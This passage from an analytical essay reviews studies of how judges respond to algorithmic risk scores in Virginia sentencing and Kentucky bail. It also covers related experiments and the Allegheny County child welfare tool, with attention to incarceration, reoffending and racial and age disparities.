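Sentences can change for many reasons, such as a new prosecutor or a crime scare. A *difference-in-differences* comparison accounts for this by subtracting the change in a group the policy did not affect. Here that group was felony defendants ineligible for the tool, such as people convicted of burglary or assault. If incarceration had fallen by 5 percentage points among eligible defendants and by 1 point among the others, the tool's estimated effect would be a 4-point drop. The method assumes that sentences in the two groups would have followed similar trends without the tool, as they had before 2002.

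The tool did not measurably reduce incarceration. In the working paper, the chance of incarceration rose by 0.3 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 1.6 points. In the appendix to the journal version, it rose by 1.0 point, with a similar margin. Neither figure differs reliably from zero, but together they make a fall of even two points unlikely. The appendix also has an estimated increase of about 4% in sentence length, which could be due to chance.

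The tool could only recommend leniency, and the tick clearly helped the people who got it, but the tool didn't reduce incarceration overall. Stevenson and Doleac infer that judges also became harsher when the tick was missing. A judge who once gave probation to a man with a couple of old theft convictions might now see an empty box, take him for a bad risk and send him to jail. Higher scorers lost roughly as much leniency as low scorers gained.

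Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the tool reduced reoffending, which should fall if the same number of people go to jail but more of them are high risk. They counted new felony convictions within three years of sentencing, so that time spent locked up would count as time without crime. In the working paper, reoffending rose by 1.0 percentage point, from a base of about 16%. In the appendix, the rise is 0.8 points and no longer statistically significant. If the three years start at release, the rise is 1.6 points and significant.

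The estimates vary with the definition of reoffending, so it would be rash to conclude that the tool increased crime. The working paper reported weak signs that new felony charges had fallen over five to seven years, but these disappeared in the revised analysis. Given these estimates, the tool probably didn't produce a large fall in crime of the kind that simulations of algorithmic bail had predicted.

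### The tool for sex offences

Virginia introduced a second sentencing tool in July 2001, for people convicted of rape or sexual assault. The commission built it from the records of 579 sex offenders, to predict a new arrest for a sex offence or another crime against a person within five years of release. Its items include age, education, employment, the offender's relationship to the victim, the place of the offence, past arrests and past treatment for mental illness or drug use. The top of the recommended range rises by 50%, 100% or 300%, depending on which of three cutoffs the defendant's score passes, so a 10-year maximum could become 15, 20 or 40 years. A low score does not change the recommendation.

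At the lowest cutoff, the tool worked as designed. Defendants just above it were 6 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated than those just below, and their sentences were about 34% longer. But when Stevenson and Doleac compared rape cases before and after the tool arrived, they found that sentences had fallen by about 24% and the chance of incarceration had dropped by 5 percentage points from 96%. Greater leniency for low scorers must have outweighed harsher treatment of high scorers.

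The working paper left sexual assault out of that comparison because the state had changed how it calculated the guidelines for those cases at the same time. Stevenson and Doleac (2023), in *The Counterintuitive Consequences of Sex Offender Risk Assessment at Sentencing*, included those cases and found a sharp increase in sentences. The change in the guidelines offers a simple explanation for the contrast with rape. The state had raised the bottom of the recommended range as well as the top for sexual assault, which made it harder for judges to be lenient, but had left the bottom unchanged for rape.

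Stevenson and Doleac suggest that rape sentences fell because a low score gives judges political cover. Judges may face public anger if they give a light sentence to a man who then attacks someone else, but they will probably never hear about it if they keep a harmless man in prison for years. A low score gives them something to cite in defense of a lighter sentence. Stevenson and Doleac call this the "Willie Horton hypothesis", after a prisoner whose crimes featured in political attack advertisements in the 1980s.

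Several judges suggested this explanation in interviews, and it fits the pattern, but the researchers had no direct test of it. They think it less likely that judges had learned these offenders were safer than assumed, because this worksheet gives no reoffending rates either. The sample is also small, since only about 245 of the felony defendants sentenced in the 2001 fiscal year were sentenced for rape.

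### Young defendants

The nonviolent tool gives so many risk points for youth that it was likely to hurt young defendants. Among people facing prison, those aged 23 or over were 15 percentage points more likely to be recommended for an alternative punishment than younger people with the same guideline sentence.

To see how judges responded, Stevenson and Doleac added a comparison to their before-and-after method, checking whether the gap between younger and older defendants changed more among people eligible for the tool than among those who were not. The gap did change more among eligible people. Relative to older defendants, those under 23 became 4 percentage points more likely to be locked up, and their sentences grew by about 12%.

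They then simulated a court that always obeyed the tool. Defendants with a tick avoided custody, and the rest got sentences predicted from just the risk score and the recommended sentence, so age affected them only through the score. Young defendants' relative chance of incarceration rose by 15 percentage points in the simulation instead of 4, and their relative sentences grew by about 45%. Judges had therefore spared young people most of the extra punishment that full compliance would have brought.

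The simulated 15-point increase depends on what counts as "obeying" a recommendation. A judge can follow a recommendation to divert someone from prison by choosing either probation or a year in jail. Across the four versions in the appendix, the simulated increase for young defendants ranges from about 8 to 16 points, always well above the actual increase. When "young" is redefined as under 30, the simulated increase is 9 points and the actual increase is 3.5.

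In the table above, defendants under 23 were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to be diverted than older defendants with the same score and recommended sentence, whether or not they had a tick. That is a large difference for people without a tick, since judges diverted only 16% of them overall. Women were about 4 points more likely to be diverted than men. The appendix shows that people under 23 also got sentences about 23% shorter than older people with the same score, recommended sentence and judge.

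Full compliance would also have kept many people out of custody, a result the 2024 version gives more prominence than the working paper did. If every defendant with a tick had avoided jail and prison, incarceration among eligible defendants would have fallen by about 19 percentage points. If those bound for prison had instead served a year in jail, it would have fallen by about 7 points. Incarceration rises in one of the four versions of this estimate, probably because that version gives everyone without a tick an average sentence, which is almost never zero. By departing from the tool's recommendations, Virginia's judges therefore protected young defendants but also incarcerated many older people who would otherwise have stayed out of custody.

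### Race

The tool does not count race, but its results differ by race. About 65% of the eligible defendants in the 2001 fiscal year were Black. Among people facing prison with the same recommended sentence, white defendants were 11 percentage points more likely to be recommended for an alternative to prison. Past incarceration, employment, sex and marital status accounted for most of the gap in scores, though employment and marital status have nothing to do with how blameworthy a defendant is.

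A racial gap in risk scores need not widen the racial gap in sentences, because judges may already treat the groups differently. Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the tool widened or narrowed the racial gap in sentences statewide, although they could not rule out a relative increase of about 12% in the sentences of Black defendants. In the appendix, they repeated the test over longer and shorter periods and with different comparison groups, and never found a reliable change.

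In the working paper, Stevenson and Doleac also measured the jump in incarceration at the cutoff separately for each judge and looked at the half with the largest jumps, who seemed to use the tool most. In these judges' courts, the chance of incarceration for Black defendants rose by about 4 percentage points relative to white defendants, and their relative sentences grew by about 17%. Part of the increase came from the scores themselves, and the rest came from judges, who were more likely to show leniency to white defendants with high scores than to Black defendants with the same scores.

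This result deserves attention but not much weight. Each judge sees few defendants near the cutoff, so some of the "responsive" judges were probably classified that way by chance. The 4-point rise is only weakly significant. Judges who use the tool a lot may also differ from their colleagues in other ways. Stevenson and Doleac treat the finding as a warning sign and decline to generalise from it.

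Stevenson and Doleac have since changed their emphasis. The working paper's abstract mentions an increase in racial disparities in the courts that used the tool most. In another abstract of the same paper, they write that judges followed recommendations for leniency more often for white defendants, but that the tool neither worsened nor reduced existing disparities. The abstract of the 2024 version does not mention race.

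The statement about leniency is also stronger than the working paper's own figures. Among people with a tick, judges diverted Black defendants 1.5 percentage points less often than white defendants, which could easily be due to chance. The gap was clear among people without a tick, at about 3 points. The appendix reports that Black defendants' sentences were about an eighth longer than those of other defendants with the same score, recommended sentence and judge.

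Simulations do not consistently show whether Black defendants would have fared better or worse if judges had always followed the tool. In the working paper's simulation, their chance of incarceration rose by almost 4 percentage points relative to white defendants. In the appendix, the result ranges from a rise of about 3 points to a fall of about 2. The gap grows when defendants recommended for a lighter sentence avoid incarceration and the rest go to prison, because white defendants receive more of these recommendations. It shrinks when the recommendation only replaces prison with a year in jail.

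### Why reoffending did not fall

Stevenson and Doleac favor the explanation that judges had aims other than preventing crime. Age is among the best predictors of reoffending, and judges were reluctant to lock people up for being young. A tool that relies on age has limited effect if judges won't act on that part of the score. Another possible explanation is that judges departed from the tool because they had better information about risk. To test this, Stevenson and Doleac built their own risk model with machine learning and checked whether judges were more lenient towards people whom it rated as safer than the official score did. They weren't, but youth and sex did predict the departures.

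This test is weak because the model used much the same records as the official tool, so it could not account for what a judge learns in the courtroom, such as that a defendant has just finished drug treatment. Researchers also cannot measure how much crime the leniency towards young people caused, because nobody knows what those who went to prison would have done outside. The explanation is still a good one, since courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy.

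Another possibility is that jail and prison make people more likely to offend later, perhaps because they lose their jobs or make criminal friends inside. Locking up more high-risk people would then prevent some crimes now but cause others later. This can be tested at the cutoff, because people just above it spent more time in custody than similar people just below it. Those above it were about 8 percentage points less likely to face a new felony charge within three years, and 6 points less likely after seven.

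The direction of this result counts against the theory, but its size is hard to believe. The missing tick led to jail or prison for only about six or seven more people in every hundred. That could hardly have prevented eight in every hundred from being charged, even allowing for the longer sentences others received. When Stevenson and Doleac counted convictions instead of charges, the difference was not statistically significant. The evidence also comes from people near the cutoff, and prison may affect the highest scorers differently.

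The tool may also be weak. Its AUC in the appendix is only 0.579, where 0.5 is guessing, which is near the bottom of the range for sentencing tools. The AUC is low partly because everyone the tool scores has a similar record, which removes the easy comparisons.

A better formula would hardly have helped. Stevenson and Doleac's model used more inputs, including race and exact age, and a method that can pick up complicated patterns, yet it reached only 0.591. Still, with both their model and the official tool, among people who stayed out of custody, the tenth with the highest scores reoffended about 14 percentage points more often than the tenth with the lowest.

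Testing the tool only on people who avoided custody is a problem, because its purpose is to find safe people among those who would otherwise be locked up. Stevenson and Doleac got around this by using a different cutoff, the one that determines whether the guidelines recommend prison. They estimated how many new charges prison prevented for people near that cutoff, and found that it prevented more among those with high risk scores. The gap between the top and bottom thirds of scores was about 13 points. This suggests the tool does provide some information about the people it was meant for.

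It is less clear how much of that information was new to judges. Before the tool existed, they already gave longer sentences to people with higher predicted scores, and a criminal record is the first thing a judge looks at. My guess, which is no substitute for data, is that an ordinal score that repeats the case file is unlikely to change an experienced judge's decision much.

### Differences between judges, and over time

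Judges seem to have relied on the tool less over time. The jump in sentences at the cutoff was largest in the first two years and had shrunk by the third. In most later periods, Stevenson and Doleac could not distinguish it from zero. The share of low-risk defendants whom judges diverted also fell, from 45–50% in the early years to 35–40% by 2017. Perhaps the training had worn off, or perhaps judges had tried the tool and decided that it gave them little useful information.

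The earlier and later diversion rates are not quite comparable, because low-risk status became much more common after the commission raised the cutoff in 2004 and revised the tool in 2013. *Judging Risk* (Garrett and Monahan, 2020) reports that 46% of the people who qualified for the tool in 2016 scored as low risk, compared with about a third in Stevenson and Doleac's early data. Judges in 2016 were therefore seeing people marked as low risk who might not have been in 2003, and may have had reason to trust the label less.

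Averages also hide large differences between judges. In a statewide survey that Stevenson and Doleac cite, only half of the judges said they always or almost always considered the tool's results, and 38% relied mainly on judicial experience. One judge told Garrett and Monahan, "I also don't go to psychics." Whether a defendant benefited from a low score could therefore depend on the judge.

Some of the variation depends more on what a county can offer than on judges' opinions. According to Stevenson and Doleac's summary of a 2019 study by Brandon Garrett, Alexander Jakubow and John Monahan, judges seem more likely to divert low-risk defendants where an alternative such as mental health treatment is available. In a county without one, a judge may agree that a woman with a drug conviction is low risk but have few options between ordinary probation and jail.

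## Whether departures from the score favour some groups over others

Virginia's judges protected young defendants from much of the harshness of the state's sentencing tool, but the evidence on race was inconclusive. Kentucky offers a better test. In 2011, a state law added a recommendation of lenient bail to risk scores that judges already had, and white defendants gained more from it than Black defendants did.

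A gap like this can come from the scores or from what judges do with them. If one group has more past convictions on record, fewer of its members will qualify for a lenient recommendation, and the results will be unequal even if judges follow every recommendation. But judges may treat people with the same score differently. A state can make the scores less unequal by changing the checklist, but that won't help much if judges keep overriding recommendations more often for Black defendants than for others with the same score.

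### How a neutral recommendation can widen a gap

Suppose a state has two bail judges, one in a rural county and one in a city, who together see 200 white and 200 Black defendants. At first they release 40 people from each group without money bail. The state then adopts a tool that ignores race. It recommends release for 160 of the white defendants and 120 of the Black defendants, who have longer records on average. The rural judge follows 70% of the release recommendations and the city judge follows 30%. Neither releases anyone without the tool's recommendation.

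| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended for release | 160 of 200 | 120 of 200 |
| Released by the rural judge | 84 of 120 recommended | 21 of 30 recommended |
| Released by the city judge | 12 of 40 recommended | 27 of 90 recommended |
| Released in total | 96 (48%) | 48 (24%) |

Both groups do better than before, but there is now a gap of 24 percentage points between them where there was none. The scores account for some of it. If the judges had followed 60% of the release recommendations for everyone, they would have released 96 white and 72 Black defendants, a gap of 12 points. The actual gap is twice as large because they followed 60% of the recommendations for white defendants and only 40% for Black defendants.

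Each judge follows the recommendations equally often for both groups, even though those two percentages look like evidence of prejudice. The gap arises because most of the white defendants appear before the judge who uses the tool, and most of the Black defendants appear before the judge who doesn't. An audit of either judge's overrides would therefore find no difference by race. To narrow the gap, the state would have to change how the city judge responds to recommendations in general.

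### Kentucky's 2011 law

Kentucky has scored defendants before trial since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed. Within 24 hours of an arrest, a pretrial officer looks up the person's record, interviews them and presents the case to a judge, who has a few minutes to set bail. The checklist in use in 2011 had 12 items worth up to 24 points. A charge pending in another case added seven points, while past misdemeanour convictions or having no verified local address added two each. Scores of 0–5 counted as low risk, 6–13 as moderate and 14 or more as high.

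Before House Bill 463 took effect on June 8, 2011, judges could ignore the risk level. The law required them to consider it. It also made bail without money the default for anyone at low or moderate risk, and judges had to give a reason for departing from that default. The default was the bigger change, because judges were already consulting the risk level in most cases. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) estimates that they did so about 80% of the time before the law. For defendants just below the high-risk cutoff, the recommendation by itself raised the use of lenient bail by 30–40%.

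Megan Stevenson, who co-wrote the Virginia sentencing study, examined the reform in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), using records of more than a million criminal cases. Judges clearly changed the kind of bail they set, but the share of defendants released before trial rose only from 63% to 67%. Bail without money didn't always lead to an extra release, because some defendants who received it would otherwise have paid. The effect also faded as judges returned to their old habits. By contrast, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) calculate that full compliance would have raised the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants by 37 percentage points.

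Stevenson found that release rates had grown more in places where judges saw mostly white defendants. Statewide, this made the reform appear to have widened the racial gap in detention. When Stevenson allowed each circuit court its own trend over time, the effect on the gap disappeared. This resembles the invented example, in which the gap came from where defendants lived.

### Black and white defendants with the same score

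Stevenson's result concerns who stayed in jail, so it does not show whether judges followed the new recommendation equally often for Black and white defendants when they set bail. Albright (2019), in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, studied this using 383,080 bail decisions about male defendants, made by 563 judges between July 2009 and June 2013. Judges were more likely to override the lenient default for Black defendants than for white defendants at the same risk level.

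Albright then tested possible reasons for the change in the racial gap by making the comparison progressively stricter. Accounting for the charge and the defendant's record, which the judge could also see, explained little of the change. Comparing defendants who came before the same judge in the same month removed most of it for low-risk defendants, so most of the change in that group came from differences between judges. For moderate-risk defendants, a gap remained even among those who came before the same judge.

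The moderate-risk result is the closest the Kentucky data come to showing that individual judges treated Black and white defendants differently. Albright suggests that coarse labels may encourage such differences. A man whose only risk factor is a pending charge scores 7, and a man who also has misdemeanour convictions, no verified address and a drug problem scores 13, but the judge hears "moderate" for both. A judge who finds the label uninformative may fill in the missing detail with assumptions about race. A less troubling possibility is that Black defendants labelled moderate had higher scores within that range than white defendants did. Albright's controls for criminal history reduce the effect of any such difference but may not eliminate it.

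In a later draft, Albright compared defendants with exactly the same score. The scoring formula had changed three months before the law took effect, so the draft used a much shorter period before the reform to keep the scores comparable. The sample had 142,089 decisions, 22,662 of them about Black defendants. Before the law, about 30% of each group received bail that required no money.

Albright used defendants with high scores as the comparison group because the law introduced no new recommendation for them. Relative to that group, lenient bail for people with low and moderate scores rose by 17.5 percentage points among white defendants and by 9.4 points among Black defendants. The reform therefore made bail more lenient for both groups, but only about half as much for Black defendants. The difference of 8 points is statistically significant but imprecise, as its standard error implies a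 plausible range from about 1 to 15 points.

The pattern across scores makes it more likely that the recommendation caused the difference. Black and white defendants with the same high score still received similar bail after the law. A gap appeared only below 14 points, where the lenient recommendation applied, and white defendants did better at every score in that range. If judges had become harsher towards Black defendants in those months for an unrelated reason, a gap should have appeared among high scorers too.

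Differences in scores explain only about a third of the racial gap in lenient bail. Black defendants had an average score of 6.4, against 5.3 for white defendants, mainly because they had more missed court dates, felony convictions and violent convictions. If judges had always followed the recommendation, Black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to receive lenient bail. Judges' discretion widened the gap to 9.3 points.

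### Differences between counties

But Albright's later draft suggests that most of the unequal following came from differences between judges. When Albright accounted for differences in how judges responded to the law, the 8-point difference shrank by 75%, to about 2 points, and was no longer statistically significant. Accounting for differences between counties had much the same effect, since Kentucky's judges usually stay in one county.

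This is possible because the share of defendants who are Black varies widely across Kentucky's counties. It is below 5% in more than half of them and over 30% in a handful. Among 114 judges with at least 50 decisions before the law and 50 after it, those whose share of Black defendants was 10 percentage points higher responded to the recommendation about 4 points less, a large difference given that the average response was around 15 points.

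Pruss's summary of this research could therefore mislead. Pruss (2023) writes in *Ghosting the Machine*, an interview study of judges in Pennsylvania, that Kentucky's judges ignored leniency recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. This is true of the state's judges as a group, but a reader could easily take it to mean that a typical judge, given a Black and a white defendant with the same score, let only the white one go without paying. The later draft offers little support for that reading.

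This doesn't rule out unequal treatment either. The remaining two points are only an estimate, and three cases a year tell us almost nothing about how a judge treats Black defendants. The two versions of the research also have different results for moderate-risk defendants, perhaps because the later one pools them with low-risk defendants and covers a much shorter period before the law. I would put more weight on the later draft because it compares people with identical scores, but the earlier result leaves the question open.

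Race could still matter even if the difference is between counties. Judges in Kentucky are elected, and Albright suggests that those in racially mixed counties may expect the recommendation to give them less protection if a released defendant commits a crime. Accounting for other explanations, including judges' experience, contested elections and local crime rates, did not weaken the relationship much. However, it stopped being statistically significant once Albright accounted for whether a county was rural. The data can't distinguish a response to defendants' race from some other difference between rural and urban courts.

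A Black defendant in a city court is less likely to have the judge follow the recommendation, whatever the cause. But the cause affects what the state should do, because training individual judges to recognise their own prejudices would do little about a gap that comes mostly from some courts ignoring the recommendation for all defendants.

### Experiments with judges and lay people

Court records can't show what a judge would have done if the same defendant had been richer or of another race. An experiment can come closer, because researchers can change one detail of an invented case and keep the rest the same. Jennifer Skeem, Nicholas Scurich and John Monahan did this with wealth in *Impact of Risk Assessment on Judges' Fairness in Sentencing Relatively Poor Defendants* (2020). They gave 340 judges a sentencing case in which the defendant was either relatively poor or relatively affluent.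 Some judges also received risk assessment results, which were the same for the poor and the affluent defendant.

| | Judges who would incarcerate, without the risk assessment | With the risk assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Relatively affluent defendant | 59.5% | 44.4% |
| Relatively poor defendant | 45.8% | 61.2% |

Judges were more lenient towards the poor defendant without the risk assessment, but more lenient towards the affluent one with it. One explanation is that a judge who is thinking mainly about blame may see poverty as a reason for mercy, since a hard life makes a crime easier to understand. A risk assessment turns the judge's attention to what the defendant will do next, and then the lack of money or a steady job looks like a danger sign, so the same assessment could make judges more worried about the poor defendant and less worried about the affluent one.

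If the judges were divided evenly, there were only about 85 in each group, so each percentage could be off by around 10 points. The evidence for the reversal is stronger. The assessment moved the two defendants' chances of incarceration apart by about 30 points in total, which would be unlikely to happen by chance. But each judge read about one invented person and nobody went to jail as a result, so the size of the effect in a real court is unknown.

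Ben Green and Yiling Chen ran a larger but less realistic test in *Disparate Interactions* (2019). They recruited people online and asked them to predict how likely defendants were to fail before trial, using descriptions based on real cases. Only some participants saw a risk score. Seeing it led them to predict higher risk for Black defendants and lower risk for white defendants. "Disparate interaction" is Green and Chen's term for people responding differently to a score depending on whom it is about.

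The study randomly chose which participants saw a score, so the score must have caused the shift. The racial difference is harder to interpret because the descriptions came from real defendants, who differed in age, charge and record as well as race. Participants might have responded to some other detail that was more common among Black defendants. They were also ordinary internet users making forecasts, without a judge's training, habits or fear of bad publicity. The study is good evidence that people can respond to a score unequally, but it gives little indication of how often judges do.

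Skeem and colleagues chose their participants better and isolated the factor they were studying, but they tested wealth instead of race. Poverty and race are related in American courts, so a judge who grows wary of poor defendants after seeing a score will probably be harsher towards Black defendants on average. The experiment doesn't show how judges would treat two defendants who had the same income and differed only in race.

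### Stereotypes and civil servants

Other officials who receive scores and recommendations about people may also be quicker to accept advice that fits a stereotype. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc call this "selective adherence" in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). This is narrower than selective following, because a judge who follows release recommendations only for shoplifters is following selectively without relying on an ethnic stereotype.

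Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested the idea in the Netherlands by asking participants to make hypothetical decisions about teachers' contracts, using a prediction of how well each teacher would perform. The researchers varied whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert, and whether a negative prediction concerned a teacher from an ethnic minority and so matched a common prejudice.

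In an experiment with 904 people, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype, and this tendency was about equally strong whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person. This suggests that replacing an algorithm with a human adviser would not remove the bias, because it comes from how people respond to advice, whatever its source.

The researchers then repeated the experiment with 1,345 civil servants and found no selective adherence. They had collected these responses soon after a national scandal in which the Dutch tax authority, relying partly on a risk-scoring algorithm, had wrongly accused thousands of parents, many from immigrant families, of childcare benefit fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

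That is believable, but the experiment can't confirm it, because nobody ran the same test on civil servants before the scandal. Officials may be less prone to the bias than the general public, or the earlier finding may have been partly due to chance. Participants may also guess an experiment's purpose and try not to appear biased, particularly when discrimination by their own government is in the news. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a bias found among volunteers also exists among professionals.

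### Discretion that narrowed a gap

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers who answer calls about possible child abuse or neglect decide which reports to investigate. A tool built from county records gives them a score for the family, which they can override. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), by Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues, compares four years of the workers' decisions with the decisions the score alone would have produced.

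The gap between the rates at which the county investigated reports about Black and white children was 9% with workers deciding, and would have been 20% under the score alone. In interviews, workers said they looked at the whole situation and allowed for the tool's limits. For instance, they might know that a family had a thick file because it had often used public services, and that nothing in the latest call suggested a child was in danger.

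The Kentucky data allow a similar comparison, with the opposite result. If judges there had always followed the tool, the racial gap in lenient bail would have been 3.3 points, but their discretion increased it to 9.3. In Allegheny, discretion cut the gap by more than half. People who override a tool can therefore widen a racial gap or narrow it, and we can't tell which just from knowing that a human makes the final decision.

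Kentucky's judges and Allegheny's workers had different jobs. The judges had a few minutes for each case and faced re-election, and their unequal response came mostly from differences between counties. The workers all belonged to one agency covering one county, so their responses could not differ by county. They also had a new report for each case, with details that the score might not reflect. Any of these differences might matter, but no study has tested which do.

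In Allegheny, the workers produced a smaller gap than the tool would have produced alone, but that doesn't show whether the gap was smaller than it would have been without the tool. The two comparisons can give different results. In Virginia, young defendants did better than they would have if judges had always followed the tool, but worse than before it existed.

The screening rates alone also don't show whether the smaller gap is better. If the county's records exaggerate the danger in Black families, the workers were correcting an error, but if some of the children whose high scores they overrode were in real danger, narrowing the gap may have left those children without help.

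### Telling bias from unequal outcomes

More recent evidence from New York City shows that gaps in outcomes are hard to interpret. *Judges in NYC Overrule Pretrial Release Recommendations, Study Finds* (Davis Vanguard, 2025) describes a study in which the city's assessment recommended release for 87% of Black defendants, 88% of Hispanic defendants and 85% of white defendants. In violent felony cases, judges' decisions differed much more between these groups.

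| | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released on recognizance | 26% | 32% | 43% |
| Bail or detention without bail | 44% | 39% | 29% |

The remaining 28–30% in each group presumably received something in between, such as supervised release. The groups therefore differed mainly in whether judges set bail or released them on a promise to return. If the assessment also recommended release at similar rates within violent felony cases, differences in scores can't explain the 17-point gap between Black and white defendants.

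The explanation for Kentucky doesn't fit New York City well. Davis Vanguard reports that judges in the Bronx and Brooklyn were the most likely to follow the tool and those in Staten Island the least likely. Staten Island has the largest share of white residents of the five boroughs, so this pattern should, if anything, make the citywide racial gap smaller. The gap between defendants in the same borough could be larger than the published figures.

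These percentages don't establish that judges are biased. "Violent felony" covers crimes of very different seriousness, and a judge may set bail for one man and release another because only the first man's case involved a gun. The assessment estimates how likely someone is to return to court, so two people with the same score may have very different charges. To show that judges follow the score unequally, researchers would have to compare defendants with similar charges and records who appeared before the same judge.

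The Allegheny data show that workers reduced a racial gap, but not that a worker would treat a Black child and a white child differently if the score and the facts were the same. Workers may have overridden the tool whenever a high score was based on old records, and such scores may have been more common for Black families. Albright's analysis comes closer to showing whether judges follow scores differently for different groups, because it compares decisions by the same judge at the same score, though it can't account for case facts missing from the data.

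The vignettes by Skeem and colleagues are the strongest evidence of bias in how people use a score, because they varied only the defendant's wealth. Court data can show whether a disparity exists in practice and how large it is, but are much worse at showing why. A 2026 review by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi still found substantial gaps in what researchers know about how judges' responses to advice vary.

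A randomized trial like Utah's could combine some of the strengths of both, because researchers can measure how much seeing the score changes the same judge's decisions about Black and white defendants. But even if the two groups were equally large, measuring the difference between the effects on each would take about four times as many cases as measuring the average effect with the same precision. It would take many more in a court where few defendants are Black.

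## Why judges follow some scores and set others aside

Researchers have several explanations for why some judges, in Kentucky and elsewhere, follow recommendations much more than others, and why the same judge follows only some of them. Judges may want protection from blame, or a respectable reason for a decision they have already made. They may not know what the tool recommends, may worry about keeping their jobs, or may have no programme to send people to.

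### Blame

Virginia's judges may have given shorter sentences in rape cases because a low score protected them from political criticism. Albright's simple model of bail makes a similar assumption, that the public blames a judge for a defendant's misconduct after lenient bail but not after money bail.

Suppose a judge gives a weight of 1 to keeping someone in jail and a weight of 5 to being blamed for leniency that goes wrong. (These numbers are invented.) If half the people given money bail can't pay it, setting money bail has an average weight of 0.5. The average weight of lenient bail, which requires no money, is 5 times the chance that the defendant misses court or is arrested again, so the judge will be lenient only if that chance is below 10%. If the state recommends leniency, the judge can share the blame with the legislature. If that lowers the weight of blame to 3, the limit rises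 to about 17%, and more defendants qualify for lenient bail even though the judge's forecasts for them haven't changed.

A recommendation might also influence judges simply by telling them the defendant's risk level. Kentucky's 2011 law lets researchers separate these effects, because it added a recommendation to risk levels that judges could already hear from a pretrial officer by phone. If recommendations only pass on the risk level, adding one should not have changed judges' decisions. If they reduce the blame judges face for leniency, lenient bail should have become more common at low and moderate risk, where the recommendation applied, but not at high risk.

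Lenient bail became more common after the law. The rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants, which had been 31%, rose by about 15 percentage points relative to the rate for high-risk defendants. Albright also compared defendants just below and just above the cutoff between moderate risk (13 points) and high risk (14 points). Those just below it already received lenient bail more often before the law, because their label was milder and fewer of them had felony convictions. Subtracting the gap before the law from the gap after it isolates the law's effect.

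| | Extra chance of lenient bail just below the high-risk line | Possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Before the law | 6.5 points | Milder label, fewer felony convictions |
| After the law | 12.7 points | The same, plus the recommendation |
| Difference | 6.2 points | The recommendation |

However, the law also made judges consider the risk level, which some had been skipping. Part of the 6.2 points could therefore come from judges who were hearing the label for the first time. Albright estimated how many had skipped it by looking at the line between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. The milder label raised the rate of lenient bail there by 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it, so Albright estimated that judges already used the label in about 80% of cases. Allowing for the largest effect the other 20% could have had reduces the 6.2 points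 to 4.6. Only 16% of people just above the high-risk line got lenient bail, so an extra 4.6 to 6.2 points is the 30–40% increase in Albright's paper.

That range leaves out sampling error, which matters because Albright had less than three months of data from before the law. But a simpler check gives a similar answer. Judges hardly needed a score to see that defendants with only a misdemeanour charge and no risk factors were low risk, yet the rate of lenient bail for this group rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

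This is good evidence that a recommendation has an effect separate from that of the score. It is weaker evidence that the effect comes from blame, which Albright did not measure. Judges may have complied because they felt bound by the legislature's wishes, or because they wanted to avoid giving a reason for an override, although a few words on the phone, such as "flight risk", were enough. Judges may also have learned something from the recommendation. A judge who hears "moderate" doesn't know what chance of failure that means, and might take the state's advice as a sign that the chance is small.

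Albright does have anecdotes suggesting that judges worry about blame. Judges in New York City have told courtrooms that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, people called for the district attorney's removal over low bail for a man who later killed, partly because the bail did not fit the man's risk assessment. Albright also cites a 2023 study in which Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang found that judges became harsher after police arrested an unrelated local defendant for a violent crime. The new defendants were no more dangerous than before, but the judges may have been more afraid of making a mistake.

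Even if recommendations protect judges, that protection was limited in Kentucky. The law recommended lenient bail for about 90% of defendants when judges were granting it to 32%. The state would have matched existing practice only by recommending it just for scores below 4. Judges moved towards the recommendation but still required money from roughly half of the defendants it covered.

### A reason to give in court

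Judges may also use a score to defend a decision they would have made without it. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 judges, 44% of those who handled bail hearings in four large urban courts in the Northwest, Midwest, South and West of the United States. Esthappan also interviewed 46 pretrial officers, prosecutors and public defenders, and watched 50 hours of hearings in the Midwestern court.

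Many judges welcomed the scores in some cases and dismissed them in others, although Esthappan had initially assumed they would do one or the other. Some relied on a score when they were short of time, since a typical hearing lasted about five minutes. One judge said a score was most useful when he had just run into court and had not read the file. Another paid attention only to very high or very low scores, because a middling one was what she would have expected anyway.

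Judges also set scores aside when they disagreed with what the tool counted. A judge whom Esthappan calls Garcia described a 62-year-old charged with possessing a tenth of a gram of crack cocaine, whose high score came from a long criminal history. Garcia refused to impose the strict conditions that pretrial staff recommended. In a hearing that Esthappan watched, Garcia detained a man with a low score because he was accused of using a gun with an extended magazine. Both times, Garcia gave more weight to the seriousness of the charge than to the score. In the gun case, this could be sensible, since the tool did not count weapons.

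Judges also used the scores for more political reasons. Judges in the Southern court said they did not want to be in tomorrow's newspaper for a decision they made today. Another judge, whom Esthappan calls Hall, admitted to citing the score when a victim wanted someone locked up and Hall preferred to set a bond. In court, judges often began by announcing that a validated risk assessment guided their decisions, then said "despite the risk score" when they departed from it.

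Interviews like these are good evidence of what judges say about scores, but not of whether a score changed a decision. Hall might have set the same bond without one. Esthappan acknowledges that the study does not systematically measure effects on release. The study also mostly uses words like "many" and "several" to describe how common a practice was. Esthappan concludes that judges use scores to justify punitive decisions, but Hall's example, one of the clearest in the study, is about justifying a lenient one.

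Judges' own accounts can mislead even when honest. Esthappan cites a 2019 national survey in which 79% of judges said they always or often decided in line with the tool's recommendations. Many judges in Virginia's 2013–14 trial could truthfully have said the same about their officers' advice, even though they refused most recommendations to release someone.

### Indifference

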